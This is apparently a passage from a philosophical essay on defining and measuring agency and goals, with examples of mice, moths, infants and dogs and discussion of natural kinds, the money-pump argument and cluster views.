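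The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it. We can add a condition to any goal that fits the mouse's behaviour and get another goal that may fit equally well.

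Experiments can narrow this down. Csibra describes one by Woodward, in which infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy, so they apparently took its goal to be the toy and not the place. We could test the mouse in a similar way by moving the cheese, swapping it for bread, or feeding the mouse first. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but we can know that a dog wants water without knowing exactly how much it wants.

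Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the grid. Each can smell the cheese and respond to what the other does. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. A measure that treats each mouse as alone could easily misclassify a bluff as a lack of interest, and taking both mice into account quickly requires too much computation. This is a serious practical problem, and it also affects moths and bats. But as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent.

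Goals are also hard to identify by looking inside the system. Two animals may want the same thing but have very different brain activity. What makes something a goal may also lie partly outside the animal. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow.

To show how hard it is to identify a system's goal, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then used a second program to predict from each network's internal numbers which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. They admit that a different program might have succeeded. It's also a stretch to say that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal, so we can learn little about dogs from this result.

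Recordings from mice by El-Gaby and colleagues suggest that the brain tracks how far a mouse has got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as further support, inferring that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it. But progress through a task is progress towards something, so El-Gaby and colleagues did find a trace of goal pursuit inside the animal.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions. They hold that a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. But how well a model fits is an objective fact, as Dennett holds of the intentional stance. Once we have decided which goal to test and which options to distinguish, we can't choose the mouse's score.

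### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided regardless of our interests, as gold presumably does. Weeds aren't a natural kind, because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. If what counts as an agent also depends on our interests, we shouldn't expect one definition to get every case right.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that whether someone is still the same person is not a further fact beyond things such as memory and character. Similarly, once we know how a dog keeps itself alive, what it perceives, how it selects its actions and how it learns, there may be nothing more to find out about whether it is an agent. The word "agent" would then be a useful summary of those facts, though it works less well for moths than for dogs and neighbours.

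Treating agency as a natural kind can also lead us to look for its perfect form, and if we think that form is maximising utility, we will see a toddler as a defective agent. The money-pump argument for maximising utility assumes that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose a child has a flute and a sticker. She prefers having both to having only the flute, but she can't say how either option compares with a skipping rope. If she accepts any swap that isn't clearly worse, an adult can give her the rope for the flute and sticker, then give her back the flute for the rope, and keep the sticker. But if she swaps only for things she definitely prefers, she will refuse the rope, and nobody can exploit her in this way, even though no single utility function can represent the gaps in her preferences.

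One could reply that this argument refutes a theory of rational choice but not the concept of agency. Most of the definitions in the table don't mention utility functions that cover everything, and some don't mention utility at all. The reply seems right about the flute. It doesn't address the comparison to personal identity, but that comparison needs a clearer standard for what counts as a natural kind. Agency may qualify as well as many biological categories do if the standard is usefulness in science, but if natural kinds need sharp boundaries, species may not qualify either.

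The philosopher James DiFrisco and his co-author Richard Gawne challenge the concept more directly, calling biological agency "a concept without a research program". As Quanta Magazine summarises their argument, agency is either a new name for something biologists already study, such as flexible behaviour, or a mysterious power that explains nothing. Saying that a moth dodged because of its agency tells us less than describing its ears and nerves would. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticised, replies that she and her colleagues use "agency" to mean a physical capacity that involves no conscious desire, and that its existence is a testable hypothesis.

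DiFrisco also thinks we can't test whether an organism devises its own goals unless it can report on its mental states. That would rule out investigating dogs and infants. Outcome devaluation can show whether a rat is pressing a lever for the sake of the food, without any report from the rat. But it doesn't show where the rat's goal came from, so DiFrisco may be right that this part of the question is much harder.

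### Clusters and purposes

Agency could also be a cluster of traits that tend to occur together, which is how Ngo treats it. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or of democracy, but we can still discuss which features matter and how they are related. A dog has most of Ngo's traits to some degree and a thermostat has hardly any, so this view classifies the clear cases correctly. An infant who can't plan may still be an agent, because no single trait is essential. The traits may occur together because natural selection would often favour the combination. An animal that can move and sense its surroundings has much to gain from learning and from steering towards what it needs.

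The cluster view helps least with the cases we are unsure about. The moth has some of the traits, but the view doesn't specify how many an agent needs. The failure of existing definitions also doesn't show that agency must be a cluster. Most of the formal ones are less than twenty years old, and someone may yet come up with a better one.

How many traits are enough may depend on what we want to use the word for. Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, says you should want an orthopaedic surgeon who thinks your body works like a machine, but not a psychotherapist who does. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says that different fields may need different concepts of agency. It uses a demanding one, which requires deliberation using a model of the world, because quantum theories of mind and free will try to explain that kind of agency. This definition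 may well exclude infants, but that doesn't matter for its purpose. Similarly, a toddler scores low for persistence on the three dimensions proposed for regulating AI systems, but that doesn't matter for regulating AI.

This is a good defence of some definitions, but it could be used to excuse any mistake. It works only if the purpose is clear in advance and the wrong verdict makes no difference to it. An ecologist has good reason to use the causal definition to find out which moths would cope if bats changed how they hunt. If the definition implied that a moth couldn't adapt, and the moth did, the ecologist would have to amend the definition or give it up.

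A definition meant to say what an agent is in the ordinary sense can't be defended by saying that "agent" is a technical term. A father who watches his three-month-old kick at a mobile may wonder whether she is trying to make it move, and telling him that economists use the word "agent" for something else doesn't answer his question.
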